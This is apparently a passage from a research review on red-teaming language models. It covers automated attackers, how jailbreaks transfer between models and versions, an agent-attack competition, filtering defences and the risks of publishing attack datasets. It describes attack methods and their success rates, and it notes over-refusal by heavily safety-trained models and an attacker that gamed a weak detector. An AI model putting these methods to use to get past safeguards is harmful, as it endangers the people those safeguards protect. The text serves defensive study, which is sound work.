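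Later comparisons of human and automated attackers have had mixed results. People beat the automated search in Nasr and colleagues' competition, while OpenAI's GPT-Red beat human testers on a fixed set of scenarios. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Kritz and colleagues from the same year in which the most capable AI attackers matched experienced human red-teamers.

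Human and automated attacks can succeed equally often yet find different failures. Panfilov and colleagues note that people discovered some strategies that automated methods don't readily produce, such as putting a request in the past tense. Automated methods with access to a model's internals find unnatural but effective inputs that people often miss. To learn how much each approach adds, a team would have to count the failures that only people found and those that only automated methods found.

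### Harms and targets outside the training

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* directly tests an attacker on unfamiliar harms. Researchers at the chip company NVIDIA took the attack goals from garak, an open-source tool that checks language models for vulnerabilities. They trained the attacker, Qwen3-8B, on some of these goals and held others back. For each attack, the attacker received a goal, a specific example of it and a suggested disguise.

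Training raised the success rate from 34% to 85% on the training goals, but only from 21% to 29% on the held-out goals. A version trained against a different target reached 38% on the held-out goals. The lower success rate on held-out goals may be partly due to how success was measured. A language model judged the attacks on training goals, while garak's detectors judged the rest. Some held-out goals scored zero because the automatically written instructions no longer matched what the detector checked for.

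Training on a range of goals probably helped. In earlier experiments, the researchers trained attackers on a single goal and rewarded them directly with a garak detector. These attackers wrote simpler attacks and exploited the detector more often. For instance, the malware detector only checks whether a reply contains code, so one attacker learned to ask for an unspecified script "for security purposes". But the researchers changed both the number of goals and the source of the reward, so either change could explain the improvement.

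The team also tried rewarding diversity directly, by giving the attacker a bonus for attacks whose embeddings differed from those of reference attacks written by the untrained model. In one configuration, the bonus slightly lowered success on the training goals but raised it on the held-out goals, and the successful attacks became more varied than the untrained model's. In the configuration that had worked best without the bonus, adding it made training collapse, and the attacker rarely succeeded even on the training goals.

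This is encouraging but weak evidence that variety helps with unfamiliar harms. The bonus always had the same weight as the reward for success, and the team lacked the computing power to try other weights. The bonus also rewarded new attacks for differing from the reference set but not from each other, so an attacker could have earned it with near-identical attacks.

Lee and colleagues also tested their attackers on ten models other than the one they were trained against, Gemma 2B. The attacker trained only for success broke Gemma 2B almost every time, but its success rate was 0% on nine of the other models and 91% on the tenth. The two-stage attacker, trained to sample varied attacks, broke the ten other models between 23% and 77% of the time.

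The narrow attacker's zeros are weaker evidence than they seem, because its 1,024 prompts were almost identical and amounted to little more than one attempt. The varied attacker made many different attempts, so it was much less likely to fail completely.

Variety on one target doesn't always carry over to another. Kwon and colleagues' stabilised attacker produced 134 groups of successful attacks on its own target, compared with 33 for grid search. On Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 35 and 31, a difference well within the variation between runs. The difference was clearer on Qwen3 4B, at 37 groups to 15.

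### Training safer models

Yun and colleagues tested whether varied attacks make better training data by training four small models to refuse 1,024 attacks from each of several methods. They then measured how often the trained models resisted every method's attacks. The table shows averages over the four models.

| Source of the training attacks | Resisted: success-only attacker | Resisted: novelty rewards | Resisted: proportional sampling | Resisted: Active Attacks |
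|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 8% | 18% | 3% | 11% |
| Success-only attacker | 100% | 83% | 63% | 45% |
| Novelty rewards | 87% | 100% | 61% | 51% |
| Proportional sampling | 93% | 84% | 98% | 72% |
| Active Attacks | 100% | 99% | 99.8% | 99.6% |

All the models learned to resist the kind of attack they had trained on. Even the narrowest training gave some protection against other attackers, but it raised resistance to Active Attacks only from 11% to 45%. Training on Active Attacks protected the models against every attacker in the experiment. The same attacks, found on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, also worked as training data for nine other models with up to 70 billion parameters, which then resisted at least 97% of attacks.

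The test attackers were less novel than a real outside attacker would be. They all started from the same small model, and the same classifier provided the rewards for those trained by reinforcement learning. A model that resists all of them may have learned to resist only what they have in common.

Kwon and colleagues' results give another reason for caution, because the number of groups an attacker found did not predict how well training on its attacks would protect a model. Grid search found 33 groups, while the ordinary proportional sampler found 18. Yet the stabilised sampler succeeded 83% of the time against a target trained on the grid search's attacks, and only 23% of the time against one trained on the ordinary sampler's. This is probably because the two samplers learn in similar ways from the same starting model, so training on one's attacks prepares a target for the other's. A defender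 may therefore benefit more from training on attacks similar to the next attacker's than from training on more varied ones.

That next attacker may also adapt. In *SEAS*, Diao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker and a target against each other for three rounds, starting from a dataset that covers five risk categories and nine attack styles. They then tested every version of the attacker on every version of the target.

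| Attacker | Original target | Target after 1 round | Target after 2 rounds | Target after 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 16% | 6% | 3% |
| After 1 round | 88% | 59% | 15% | 7% |
| After 2 rounds | 91% | 91% | 51% | 25% |
| After 3 rounds | 95% | 97% | 93% | 74% |

Varied training data made the target much safer against known attacks but did not make it hard to break. The original attacker's success rate fell from 55% to 3%, and on a fixed set of test prompts from the same dataset, the final target failed 7% of the time, down from 62%. However, an attacker that had trained for as many rounds as the target succeeded 55%, 59%, 51% and 74% of the time, with no sign that the target was pulling ahead.

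### Refusals of harmless requests

A model could score 100% on any of these tests by refusing everything. Yun and colleagues checked for damage with six tests of general ability. Scores barely changed, but those six tests are not designed to catch refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

*AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports both resistance to attacks and refusals of harmless requests. Its defence adjusts selected attention heads, the parts of a language model that relate words to one another. In one experiment, the researchers varied only the kinds of harmful examples used to train the defence.

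| Harmful examples in training | Attacks rejected | Benign requests passed | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 96.4% | 98.5% | 10.3% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 98.3% | 97.0% | 11.1% |
| Jailbreaks found with the GCG algorithm | 97.2% | 98.0% | 11.4% |
| All three | 96.6% | 97.7% | 10.1% |

A model given no jailbreaks in this training rejected almost as many attacks as one trained on all three kinds, and varied examples didn't noticeably reduce wrongful refusals either. Of all these results, this is the hardest to reconcile with the case for varied training data. Perhaps the defence strengthens the model's own ability to recognise harmful requests, which may still partly work when a request is disguised.

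Other defences generalise less well. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a test of Llama Guard, a separate model that screens messages. Llama Guard blocked 72% of 100 plain unsafe requests, but did much worse when the researchers disguised the same requests with three types of jailbreak not in its training data. The variety of attacks a defence needs in training therefore seems to depend on how the defence works.

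A developer can test whether training carries over to new kinds of attack by leaving an entire attack family out of the training data. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a test in which a classifier trains on all but one type of jailbreak and then has to recognise the missing type. This is much more demanding than holding back a random tenth of the attacks, because a random sample would contain reworded versions of the training attacks.

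### Whether one example per family is enough

If defences can learn quickly from a few examples, developers may not need a large and varied collection of attacks in advance. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, suggest that they watch for new jailbreaks and block each kind soon after it appears. The method that worked best in their experiments has three steps:

1. Take one successful example of each jailbreak strategy.
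2. Have a language model write 1,000 imitations of each example, spread over different harmful requests.
3. Train a filter on the examples, the imitations and ordinary user messages, and set its threshold so that it refuses about as many requests as before.

With one example of each of six strategies, this cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240, and by a factor of more than 15 against modified versions of the strategies. Much of the reduction came from the imitations. Across both kinds of test, the average success rate was 12% without them and about 1.3% with them. The filter wrongly refused only slightly more harmless messages than before, but this result probably looks better than it should because the test messages came from the same public collection as the ordinary messages in its training.

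Every modified attack belonged to a family that the filter had already been exposed to. One test replaced a Caesar cipher with Morse code, and another added more examples to a prompt that already relied on many. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can easily produce variety within a family from one example, but not that a filter can stop attacks from an unfamiliar family. A developer whose attacker used only one of the six strategies would have no examples of the other five to generate variants from, so rapid response makes it more useful to search for new families and less useful to search for new wordings.

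Later work on rapid response has kept a separate search for new attacks. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) found that jailbreaks change fairly slowly, which suits a detector that developers retrain regularly. The researchers acknowledge that such a detector would do poorly against an entirely new technique, so they add monitoring for signs that a model has broken its safety rules, whatever the attack looks like.

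*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a similar system in commercial use at the security company Sangfor. Staff collect new techniques from customers, internal red-teaming, research papers and security forums, and supply at least 30 examples of each. The system also looks for conversations unlike anything in the filter's training data, because a request on an unfamiliar harmful topic can get through without any jailbreak. People decide whether a cluster of such conversations is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what users ask about, or noise.

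The approach also requires someone to notice the first successful attack and the developer to respond before it does much damage. Peng and colleagues accept that this may be inadequate where a single answer could cause serious harm. A developer can reasonably wait for examples of attacks that produce insults or bad advice, but has a much stronger reason to find attack families in advance if they could produce help with weapons.

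### Capability or variety

Attackers' capability may matter more than their diversity. Panfilov and colleagues tested four existing attack methods on more than 600 pairings of 22 attacker models with 29 targets. They first removed the attackers' safety training so that refusals wouldn't distort the results. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, with a rank correlation above 0.84.

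For a given target, what mattered was the gap between the two models' scores. The researchers convert each score p to logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) and define

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

The median trend across targets was then

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

If the attacker and target have equal scores, the predicted success rate is 31%. An attacker scoring 60% should break a target scoring 40% about 65% of the time. With the scores reversed, the prediction falls to 10%. A request counts as broken if any of up to 25 attempts succeeds, and the rate for each attacker-target pair comes from the best of the four methods for that pair.

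The trend didn't fit four early Llama models, which were much harder to break than their scores suggested. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that heavy safety training is the reason, and note that the Llama 2 models in this group sometimes refused harmless requests.

Capability clearly explains much of an attacker's success, but the researchers didn't vary the variety of attacks independently, so the experiment doesn't show that variety is unimportant. One of their results supports using several methods. PAIR and TAP, which revise single messages, had the highest success rates overall, while a multi-turn method and a persuasion method did better on the more robust targets. A team that used only the method with the highest average success rate would have found fewer failures in those targets.

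Kwon and colleagues compared attackers that began as copies of the same model, so capability was roughly constant. The difference between 3 groups of successes and 134 therefore came from the training method rather than capability.

A stronger attacker doesn't reliably produce more varied attacks. When Yun and colleagues replaced their attacker with one about twice the size, its success rate rose from 87% to 97%, but the mean cosine distance between its attacks fell from 0.78 to 0.65. Lee and colleagues, however, found that a larger attacker improved both success and variety. Both experiments used small attackers, and until someone varies capability and variety separately in much larger ones, a developer with a very strong attacker still has good reason to measure how varied its attacks are.

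## When an attack on one model works on another

An attack transfers if it succeeds on one model and then works unchanged on another. Transfer lets an outsider develop attacks on a model with downloadable weights, where nobody else can see the attempts, and then use them on a commercial product. How often this works varies widely. Some attacks have worked on models from several companies, while others stopped working even on the original model after it had a little more training.

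### Transfer rates and baselines

The transfer rate from model A to model B is the share of A's successful attacks that also succeed on B:

transfer rate from A to B = attacks that succeed on both / attacks that succeed on A

Suppose a team tries 1,000 prompts on both models. On A, 200 succeed, and 60 of those also succeed on B, so the transfer rate is 30%. That looks like evidence of a shared weakness. But if 250 of the 1,000 prompts succeed on B, a prompt picked at random from the pool already has a 25% chance. Dividing the transfer rate by this baseline gives the lift:

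lift = 30% / 25% = 1.2

A prompt that succeeds on A is only a fifth more likely than average to succeed on B, so the 30% transfer rate is mostly due to B being easy to break. If only 75 prompts had succeeded on B, including the same 60 that succeeded on both models, the transfer rate would still be 30% but the lift would be 4, and the two models would clearly have weaknesses in common. The transfer rate matters to an outsider who wants to break B, but a developer who wants to know what A's failures predict about B needs the lift.

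The transfer rate also depends on the direction. With 250 successes on B, the rate from B to A is 24% (60/250), although the lift is 1.2 both ways. When two models are tested on the same prompts and some prompts break both, the transfer rate is always higher from the harder-to-break model to the easier one. Researchers often report this pattern, and part of it follows from how the rate is calculated.

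Published transfer figures are hard to compare because researchers define them differently. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, uses the definition above. Xu and colleagues count every prompt made for A, whether or not it worked on A. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, report the share of all prompts that work on both models. If the team had made all 1,000 prompts for A, these definitions would give 30%, 25% and 6% for the same results.

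### Which kinds of attack transfer

Xu and colleagues' survey has one of the broader comparisons of attack transfer. They used 13 attack methods to make prompts on four source models (DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B), then tried the prompts on three targets (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B). The last column of the table is each method's average success rate on the targets divided by its average on the sources, with both averages taken from the survey.

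| Method | Kind of attack | Success on sources | Success on targets | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | Text optimised using the model's token probabilities | 74% | 43% | 0.58 |
| PAP | Persuasive rewriting | 48% | 36% | 0.74 |
| ReNeLLM | Request disguised as an ordinary task | 79% | 32% | 0.41 |
| ActorBreaker | Conversation over several turns | 63% | 31% | 0.48 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Language model with a library of strategies | 41% | 30% | 0.73 |
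| PAIR | Language model that revises its attempts | 39% | 28% | 0.73 |
| Flip | Reordered text | 44% | 23% | 0.52 |
| Multijail | Translation into other languages | 30% | 19% | 0.64 |
| CodeAttacker | Request framed as code | 53% | 18% | 0.34 |
| DrAttack | Request split into parts | 26% | 11% | 0.44 |
| GPTFuzzer | Variations on human-written templates | 50% | 8% | 0.16 |
| BON | Many small random edits | 18% | 4% | 0.22 |
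| CipherChat | Ciphers | 29% | 4% | 0.13 |

Even the best method failed on the targets more than half the time. The comparison also has no baseline, such as how often the three targets comply with the undisguised requests, so it doesn't show whether attacks succeeded because they carried over or because the targets were easy to break.

Many researchers expect readable prompts to transfer better than optimised strings. Every capable model should interpret a persuasive paragraph in much the same way, whereas a string tuned to one model's internals may exploit details that other models lack. The survey partly supports this. PAP, AutoDAN-Turbo and PAIR, which all produce fluent text, kept about three quarters of their success, while ciphers and random edits kept less than a quarter. But GPTFuzzer's templates are also readable and kept only 16%, and LLM-Adaptive, which had the highest success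 rate on the targets, relies on optimisation. Xu and colleagues think it transfers because it exploits the tendency of all language models to continue a text the way it began. Readability may therefore matter mainly because readable attacks tend to exploit something models have in common.

The survey also averages a transfer ratio over the pairings of models. The ratio is the success rate on the target divided by the rate on the source. None of the 13 methods did better on the targets than on the sources overall, but the average ratio is above 1 for PAIR, Flip and DrAttack. Xu and colleagues suggest that prompts made against a well-defended source can fail there and still break a weaker target. That may be true, but the averages exaggerate it, because a very low success rate on one source produces a large ratio. DrAttack succeeded only 2.5% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a success rate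 of 11% on the targets gives a ratio of more than 4 for that source.

### Similar models and strong attacks

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested two possible causes of transfer, how strong an attack is on the source model and how similarly the source and target models represent ordinary text. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and sent the resulting 10,329 prompts to 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each model answered each prompt ten times, and a judge scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how helpful and harmful it was. An attack's strength is its average score on the source model. It succeeds on the target model if the highest-scoring of the ten answers scores at least 0.5.

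To measure similarity, the researchers gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its internal activations. For every prompt, they listed the 100 others that the model represented most similarly, its nearest neighbours. They then compared the lists from the two models:

similarity = neighbour pairs in both models / neighbour pairs in either model

If two models share 50 of their 100 neighbours for every prompt, the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. The prompts are harmless, so the measure doesn't depend on what either model refuses.

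Angell and colleagues then calculated how well a prompt's strength on the source predicts its success on the target. Their measure is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that breaks the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that fails. A value of 50% means that strength on the source doesn't help predict success, and 100% means that it predicts success perfectly. A weak target doesn't by itself raise this figure, so the measure avoids the baseline problem.

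Prediction generally improved with similarity, and no pair of very similar models had poor prediction. Some dissimilar pairs also had good prediction, so attacks can transfer between dissimilar models. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of those are versions of Llama 70B. Models in the same family also tend to share training data and safety methods, which could cause both the similarity and the shared failures.

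Angell and colleagues found that weaker judges greatly exaggerated transfer because they often counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, even if it contained nothing harmful.

### What an attack does inside the model

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked for causes of transfer inside the target model. They studied suffixes, the nonsense strings that GCG optimises to go at the end of a harmful request. For each of four small models, they generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests, then tested all 10,000 on the requests they weren't made for.

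The analysis relies on a refusal direction. Researchers average a model's activations over harmful prompts, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract the second average from the first. The result, v, is a direction in the model's internal space that is associated with refusing. If a is the activation for a plain request and a′ is the activation for the same request with a suffix,

suffix push = a · v − a′ · v

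A large push means the suffix makes the request look much less like something to refuse. Ball and colleagues also measured how closely the plain request aligns with the refusal direction, and how far the suffix shifts the activation in all other directions. They estimated the effects of these factors together. In the table, a positive number means that more of that factor makes success more likely.

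| Factor | Qwen2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2's suffixes on Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request aligned with refusal | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 | −1.26 |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 | 1.34 |
| Shift in other directions | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Each value is the change in the log-odds of success when the factor rises by one standard deviation. A value of 1.34 multiplies the odds of success by e^1.34, or about 3.8, when the other factors are at their averages. All values are statistically significant except the −0.18 for Llama 3.2.

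The push away from refusal had the largest effect on success for every model except Vicuna. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation in success. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. These attacks seem to weaken refusal in general, largely regardless of the request's subject.

There is much less evidence about transfer between models, because Ball and colleagues tested only one pair. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, the better defended of the two, worked fairly often on Qwen2.5, and the same factors mattered. So few suffixes from Qwen2.5 worked on Llama 3.2 that the analysis found no significant effects in that direction. The push also helps explain transfer more than predict it, since a team can measure it only by running the attack on a model whose activations it can read.

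### Attacks that fail to transfer

The best-known early evidence for transfer came from GCG strings. Cai and colleagues cite success rates above 85% on GPT-3.5 and above 45% on GPT-4 and Claude 1 for strings made on two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco. Such results led people to call the strings universal. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested transfer among 13 open models and found it inconsistent. One possible reason for the difference is that Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, so it may have resembled GPT-3.5 more closely than most open models do.

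Attacks hidden in images transferred even less well. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 40 open models that read both images and text. The researchers adjusted the pixels of an image until the model gave harmful answers to a wide range of requests. This worked on every model they attacked, usually within 500 steps. But images made on a single model didn't transfer to any other, even when the two models contained the same language model or the same image-processing component. Making an image that broke eight models at once took no longer than making one that broke a single model, but those images failed on every model outside the group.

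Schaeffer and colleagues then tried models that were nearly copies of each other. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and helpful the answers were.

| Model tested with the image | Score without the attack | Score with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The attacked model itself | not given | about 88% |
| Same starting point, trained on additional data | about 15% | 40% to 60% |
| Same model, trained for three passes through the data instead of one | about 30% | about 40% |

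The last row shows why a baseline matters. A score of 40% would suggest substantial transfer if the model hadn't already scored about 30% without the attack. The image also failed completely on a model built from the same parts but trained in two stages instead of one. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that further training changes a model's internal representations enough to undo this kind of attack. They report that a serious effort to find transferable image attacks mostly failed, but they don't claim that such attacks are impossible.

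Angell et al., Ball et al. and Schaeffer et al. all increased transfer or attack success by acting on the factors they had identified. This makes it more likely that those factors are causes and not just signs of a common origin.

Most of the positive and negative results are compatible if transfer depends on how much the target shares the features that the attack exploits. An optimised image depends on precise numerical details of the model, which even a little more training can change. A GCG string is less fragile but still works much better on some models than on others. A persuasive argument or a false claim of authority exploits how models interpret language and whom they obey, which most assistants learn in similar ways. The target's defences also matter. Angell and colleagues note that transfer has been especially hard to achieve against models with heavy safety training. An attack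 that the target's developer has specifically blocked will fail however similar the models are.

### Weaknesses that pass from one version to the next

Successive versions of a model usually have much in common, so an old attack is an obvious one to try on a new release. FAR.AI did this with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report that the model refused every harmful request they made directly. They then used, unchanged, a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It succeeded on 100% of the requests, which covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism.

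Two other attacks on V4-Pro each succeeded 99.6% of the time, but took an attacker about 45 and 150 minutes. The old jailbreak took about 15 minutes and required no special access. The plain requests never worked, so the success can be attributed to the jailbreak. Struppek and colleagues' result shows that a jailbreak can transfer from V3.2 to V4-Pro, but measuring how often this happens would require trying a whole set of V3.2 jailbreaks. The result also shows that DeepSeek either hadn't tested its new model against a known public attack or hadn't fixed the problem. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using the jailbreak, because DeepSeek can't patch their copies.

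An attack that works on one version of a model doesn't always work on the next. In FAR.AI's leaderboard tests, Grok 4.5 resisted the biology jailbreaks that had worked on Grok 4.3, although it was no better protected in other areas.

### The 2025 agent competition

The largest body of evidence on transfer comes from a public competition to attack AI agents. The security company Gray Swan AI ran it in March and April 2025 with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the results. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models, for prizes worth $171,800. In each of 44 scenarios, the attacker had to get an agent with simulated tools to break a specific rule. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly in every type of scenario.

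The organisers then replayed successful attacks from each model on the others. Attacks that had worked on the more robust models transferred best. This is partly because they were mostly replayed on less robust models, but they also did better than attacks from weaker models when both were tried on the same targets. Attacks that succeed against a robust model are probably stronger in general, as we would expect from Angell and colleagues' results.

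Attacks on OpenAI's o3 were among the most transferable, but the ranking of sources needs some caution because o3 joined the competition late. By then, participants may have been reusing attacks that had already worked on other models. If so, some of the apparent transfer from o3 was actually transfer from those models to o3.

Models from the same company, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks. Some attacks also worked on models from different companies. One template, with only the harmful task changed, worked in 45% to 58% of the scenarios on three Gemini models and in 33% on models from Cohere and Meta. A jailbreak found on one company's product may therefore work on its competitors' products too. More capable models were not reliably better protected against transferred attacks. For example, o3-mini and o4-mini had similar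 capabilities but very different failure rates.

The organisers chose 4,700 of the successful attacks for a benchmark and ran it on 19 models. With one attack per scenario, each model broke the rules in between 20% and 60% of scenarios. With ten, most models failed in nearly all of them. Many of these models had been in the competition, so some of the attacks were being rerun on the models they were first found on. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini are better evidence of transfer because they weren't in the competition, and they too failed in most scenarios within ten attacks.

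These models are now several generations old, so their failure rates are a poor guide to how current models would do, but the attack strategies have lasted longer. One common approach in the competition was to insert text that imitates the target's own reasoning, and the prompt injection that OpenAI's GPT-Red found uses broadly the same idea.

### Using transfer as a defence

Transfer can help defenders as well. If an attack made for a large model also affects a small one, a developer can try each incoming prompt on the small model first. Cai and colleagues built a filter on this principle:

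1. A very small draft model, with 125 or 135 million parameters, writes 20 answers to the user's prompt.
2. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, checks each answer together with the prompt.
3. If more than 15% of the answers are unsafe, which means at least four of the 20, the system refuses the prompt. Otherwise the large model answers it.

The user never sees the drafts, so they can be badly written. The attack also doesn't have to transfer reliably. If each draft has an independent 30% chance of being unsafe, the filter catches the attack 89% of the time. For an ordinary prompt with a 1% chance per draft, the filter almost never raises a false alarm. But if an attack makes only 10% of drafts unsafe, the filter catches it just 13% of the time.

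The better of the two draft models cut the rate of missed attacks by an average of 32% compared with the same classifier reading only the prompt. The reduction was 57% for GCG strings but less than 8% for AutoDAN's more readable prompts. The filter and the classifier alone both passed 98% of harmless prompts. The filter took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds to catch an attack. Checking the large model's finished answer took much longer, up to 334 seconds for one model, because the model had to write the whole answer first.

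It is debatable how much of this is transfer. A model with 125 million parameters may have few safeguards to break, so it could produce unsafe text just because the prompt is about something unsafe. Cai and colleagues compared jailbreaks with harmless prompts. Comparing the jailbreaks with undisguised harmful requests would have shown how much the jailbreaking contributes. The harmless prompts were ordinary writing and reasoning tasks, which are easier to tell apart from attacks than a novelist's or nurse's questions about poison would be.

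An adaptive attacker would look for prompts that break the large model but not the small one. Cai and colleagues argue that this is difficult because the two models divide text into tokens differently. Many other defences have failed against adaptive attacks, so using the filter alone would be unwise.

### Why a diverse set is more likely to transfer

An outsider with a set of attacks from model A needs only one of them to work on model B. Suppose the set has ten attacks, and each has a 10% chance of transferring. If they come from ten independent families, the chance that at least one works is

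1 − 0.9^10 = 65%

If all ten are variants of one family, they will mostly succeed or fail together. With perfect correlation, the chance stays at 10%, however many variants the outsider has. Cases in between follow from the same beta-binomial model as the bounds on failed attacks:

| Correlation between the ten attacks' outcomes | Chance that at least one works on B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 52% |
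| 0.5 | 26% |
| 0.9 | 13% |
| 1 | 10% |

The 65% figure is optimistic for the attacker because different attack families are rarely independent. A model may resist most of them at once if it has had strong safety training, or be vulnerable to all of them if it has had almost none.

The few experiments that allow a comparison fit this pattern. Lee and colleagues' narrow attacker broke another model either almost every time or not at all, as one would expect if its attacks all belonged to one family, while their varied attacker had some success on every model. In the agent competition, success rose steeply between one attack per scenario and ten. If each attack had an independent 30% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 97% of the time. Ten versions of one trick would have added little to the first. Random variation in the models' answers probably accounts for some of the rise.

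If 29 independent families of attack each have a 10% chance of working on a new model, the chance that at least one works is 95%. Developers therefore have reason to keep attacks from many families, including ones found on older models and on competitors' products, and to run them all on each new release. Anyone else who obtains the collection has the same 95% chance. A diverse collection is therefore a much better test than a thousand rewordings of one jailbreak, but also much more dangerous to leak or publish.

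## Publishing or withholding datasets of attacks

Some researchers have published their attacks in full, some have removed the most dangerous material first, and others have published only statistics. A public collection helps other people train safer models and check the original results, but it also saves attackers work. Which effect is larger depends mainly on whether the attacks still work, how easily attackers could have found them on their own, and whether anyone can fix the weaknesses.

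### What researchers have released and held back

In August 2022 Ganguli and colleagues published their 38,961 human-written attacks on GitHub. Each record contains the full conversation, the attacker's rating of how well the attack worked, automatic scores for harmfulness and an anonymous ID for the attacker. Few other researchers could have afforded to collect the data. The crowdworkers alone cost at least $60,000, and engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. A smaller public set of about 5,000 attacks had already proved useful, and the team wanted to encourage other developers to share what they learned from red teaming.

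Ganguli and colleagues also saw reasons to keep the data private. Someone could use it to train a model to be harmful, or to find a weakness that a deployed product still had. Readers might come across upsetting material, and critics might publicise the worst examples to embarrass the company. The team removed conversations that seemed to contain personal details, such as addresses or passport numbers, though its pattern search may have missed some. It also consulted academics and people at three companies deploying language models, and they generally favoured release. The team still felt it had made the decision largely alone, and it called for a neutral forum where developers could discuss such questions.

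*WildTeaming at Scale* presents WildJailbreak, a public set of 262,000 synthetic prompts with answers. The researchers released it in 2024 because the leading companies kept their safety training data secret, even when they published their models' weights. The set contains plain harmful requests, disguised harmful requests, and harmless requests that resemble each kind. The harmless ones are meant to teach a model not to refuse everything that looks suspicious.

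Earlier public data had much less variety. In 500 prompts from the Anthropic collection that contains the red-team attacks, the researchers found an average of 1.8 jailbreak tactics per prompt, compared with 6.3 in jailbreaks by real chatbot users. The comparison somewhat favours the users, because the researchers kept only the user prompts that drew harmful answers.

Scale AI published a much smaller set of 537 successful human jailbreaks, containing 2,912 prompts. Li and colleagues added the red-teamers' notes on how they designed each attack, and a list of tactics the company had built up over dozens of commercial projects. Before the release they removed "sensitive and export-controlled information". In some tests the red-teamers had asked for hazardous biology knowledge, so an unedited release could have revealed dangerous answers as well as the prompts that produced them.

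Tava went further and kept all the attacks private, along with the target's answers and the trained attackers' weights. The paper gives numerical results, a short description of each of seven attack families, and the share of successes in each. It lists the decision to withhold the rest under "Containment" but doesn't argue for it.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* is unclear about whether the organisers of the 2025 agent competition will publish their 4,700 selected attacks. It announces plans to release the test cases publicly, but also to keep the benchmark as a private leaderboard to prevent misuse and overfitting. It prints several attacks that worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the most robust models in the competition.

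### The case for release

Publishing attacks lets other people check whether they worked. Readers could see that two of Hong and colleagues' supposedly toxic replies were merely absurd, because the paper printed them. Outsiders can't check the verdicts of Tava's judge in the same way. They would have to repeat the experiment, which would produce different attacks.

Public data also helps developers who can't afford a red team. *WildTeaming at Scale* trained models on different amounts of WildJailbreak mixed with ordinary instruction data. More safety data steadily improved resistance to both plain and disguised requests, with little or no loss of general ability. Training on one kind of request gave some protection against the other, but training on both worked best. A small developer can get these benefits by downloading the dataset and training on it, although its model may still be weak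 against attacks unlike those in the dataset.

A shared set of attacks lets everyone run the same test and helps outsiders question a developer's claims. Ganguli and colleagues note that most organisations have strong reasons to withhold their red-team findings, because the material is offensive and may reveal embarrassing facts about their systems. They expect this problem to grow as more capable models produce worse failures. Their own data allows a fair amount of scrutiny. For example, it identifies workers by anonymous numbers, so anyone can study whether the most prolific workers used many strategies or repeated a few.

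The first red-team model depended on public data. According to Ganguli and colleagues, Perez and colleagues built their 2022 method using the earlier set of about 5,000 human attacks. Without it, they would have had to pay for similar conversations before starting. An outsider who wanted to automate attacks could have used the same data.

### The case against release

A published attack may keep working for a long time. A company that runs its own model can add a filter or retrain the model, but it can't change copies that other people have downloaded. Some developers also fail to act on public attacks, as with the old jailbreak that Struppek and colleagues reused on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

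Even blocked attacks can help people create new ones. Anyone with a list of tactics could have a language model combine them into new attacks, as in *WildTeaming at Scale*. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that adapting existing attacks to new uses takes little effort, because some templates can be reused by changing only the harmful task.

Someone could also train a harmful model on published red-team conversations by rewarding the answers that the original developers wanted to prevent. Ganguli and colleagues mention a similar case, GPT-4chan, which an independent researcher trained in 2022 on posts from a forum known for racist and sexist content and later deployed.

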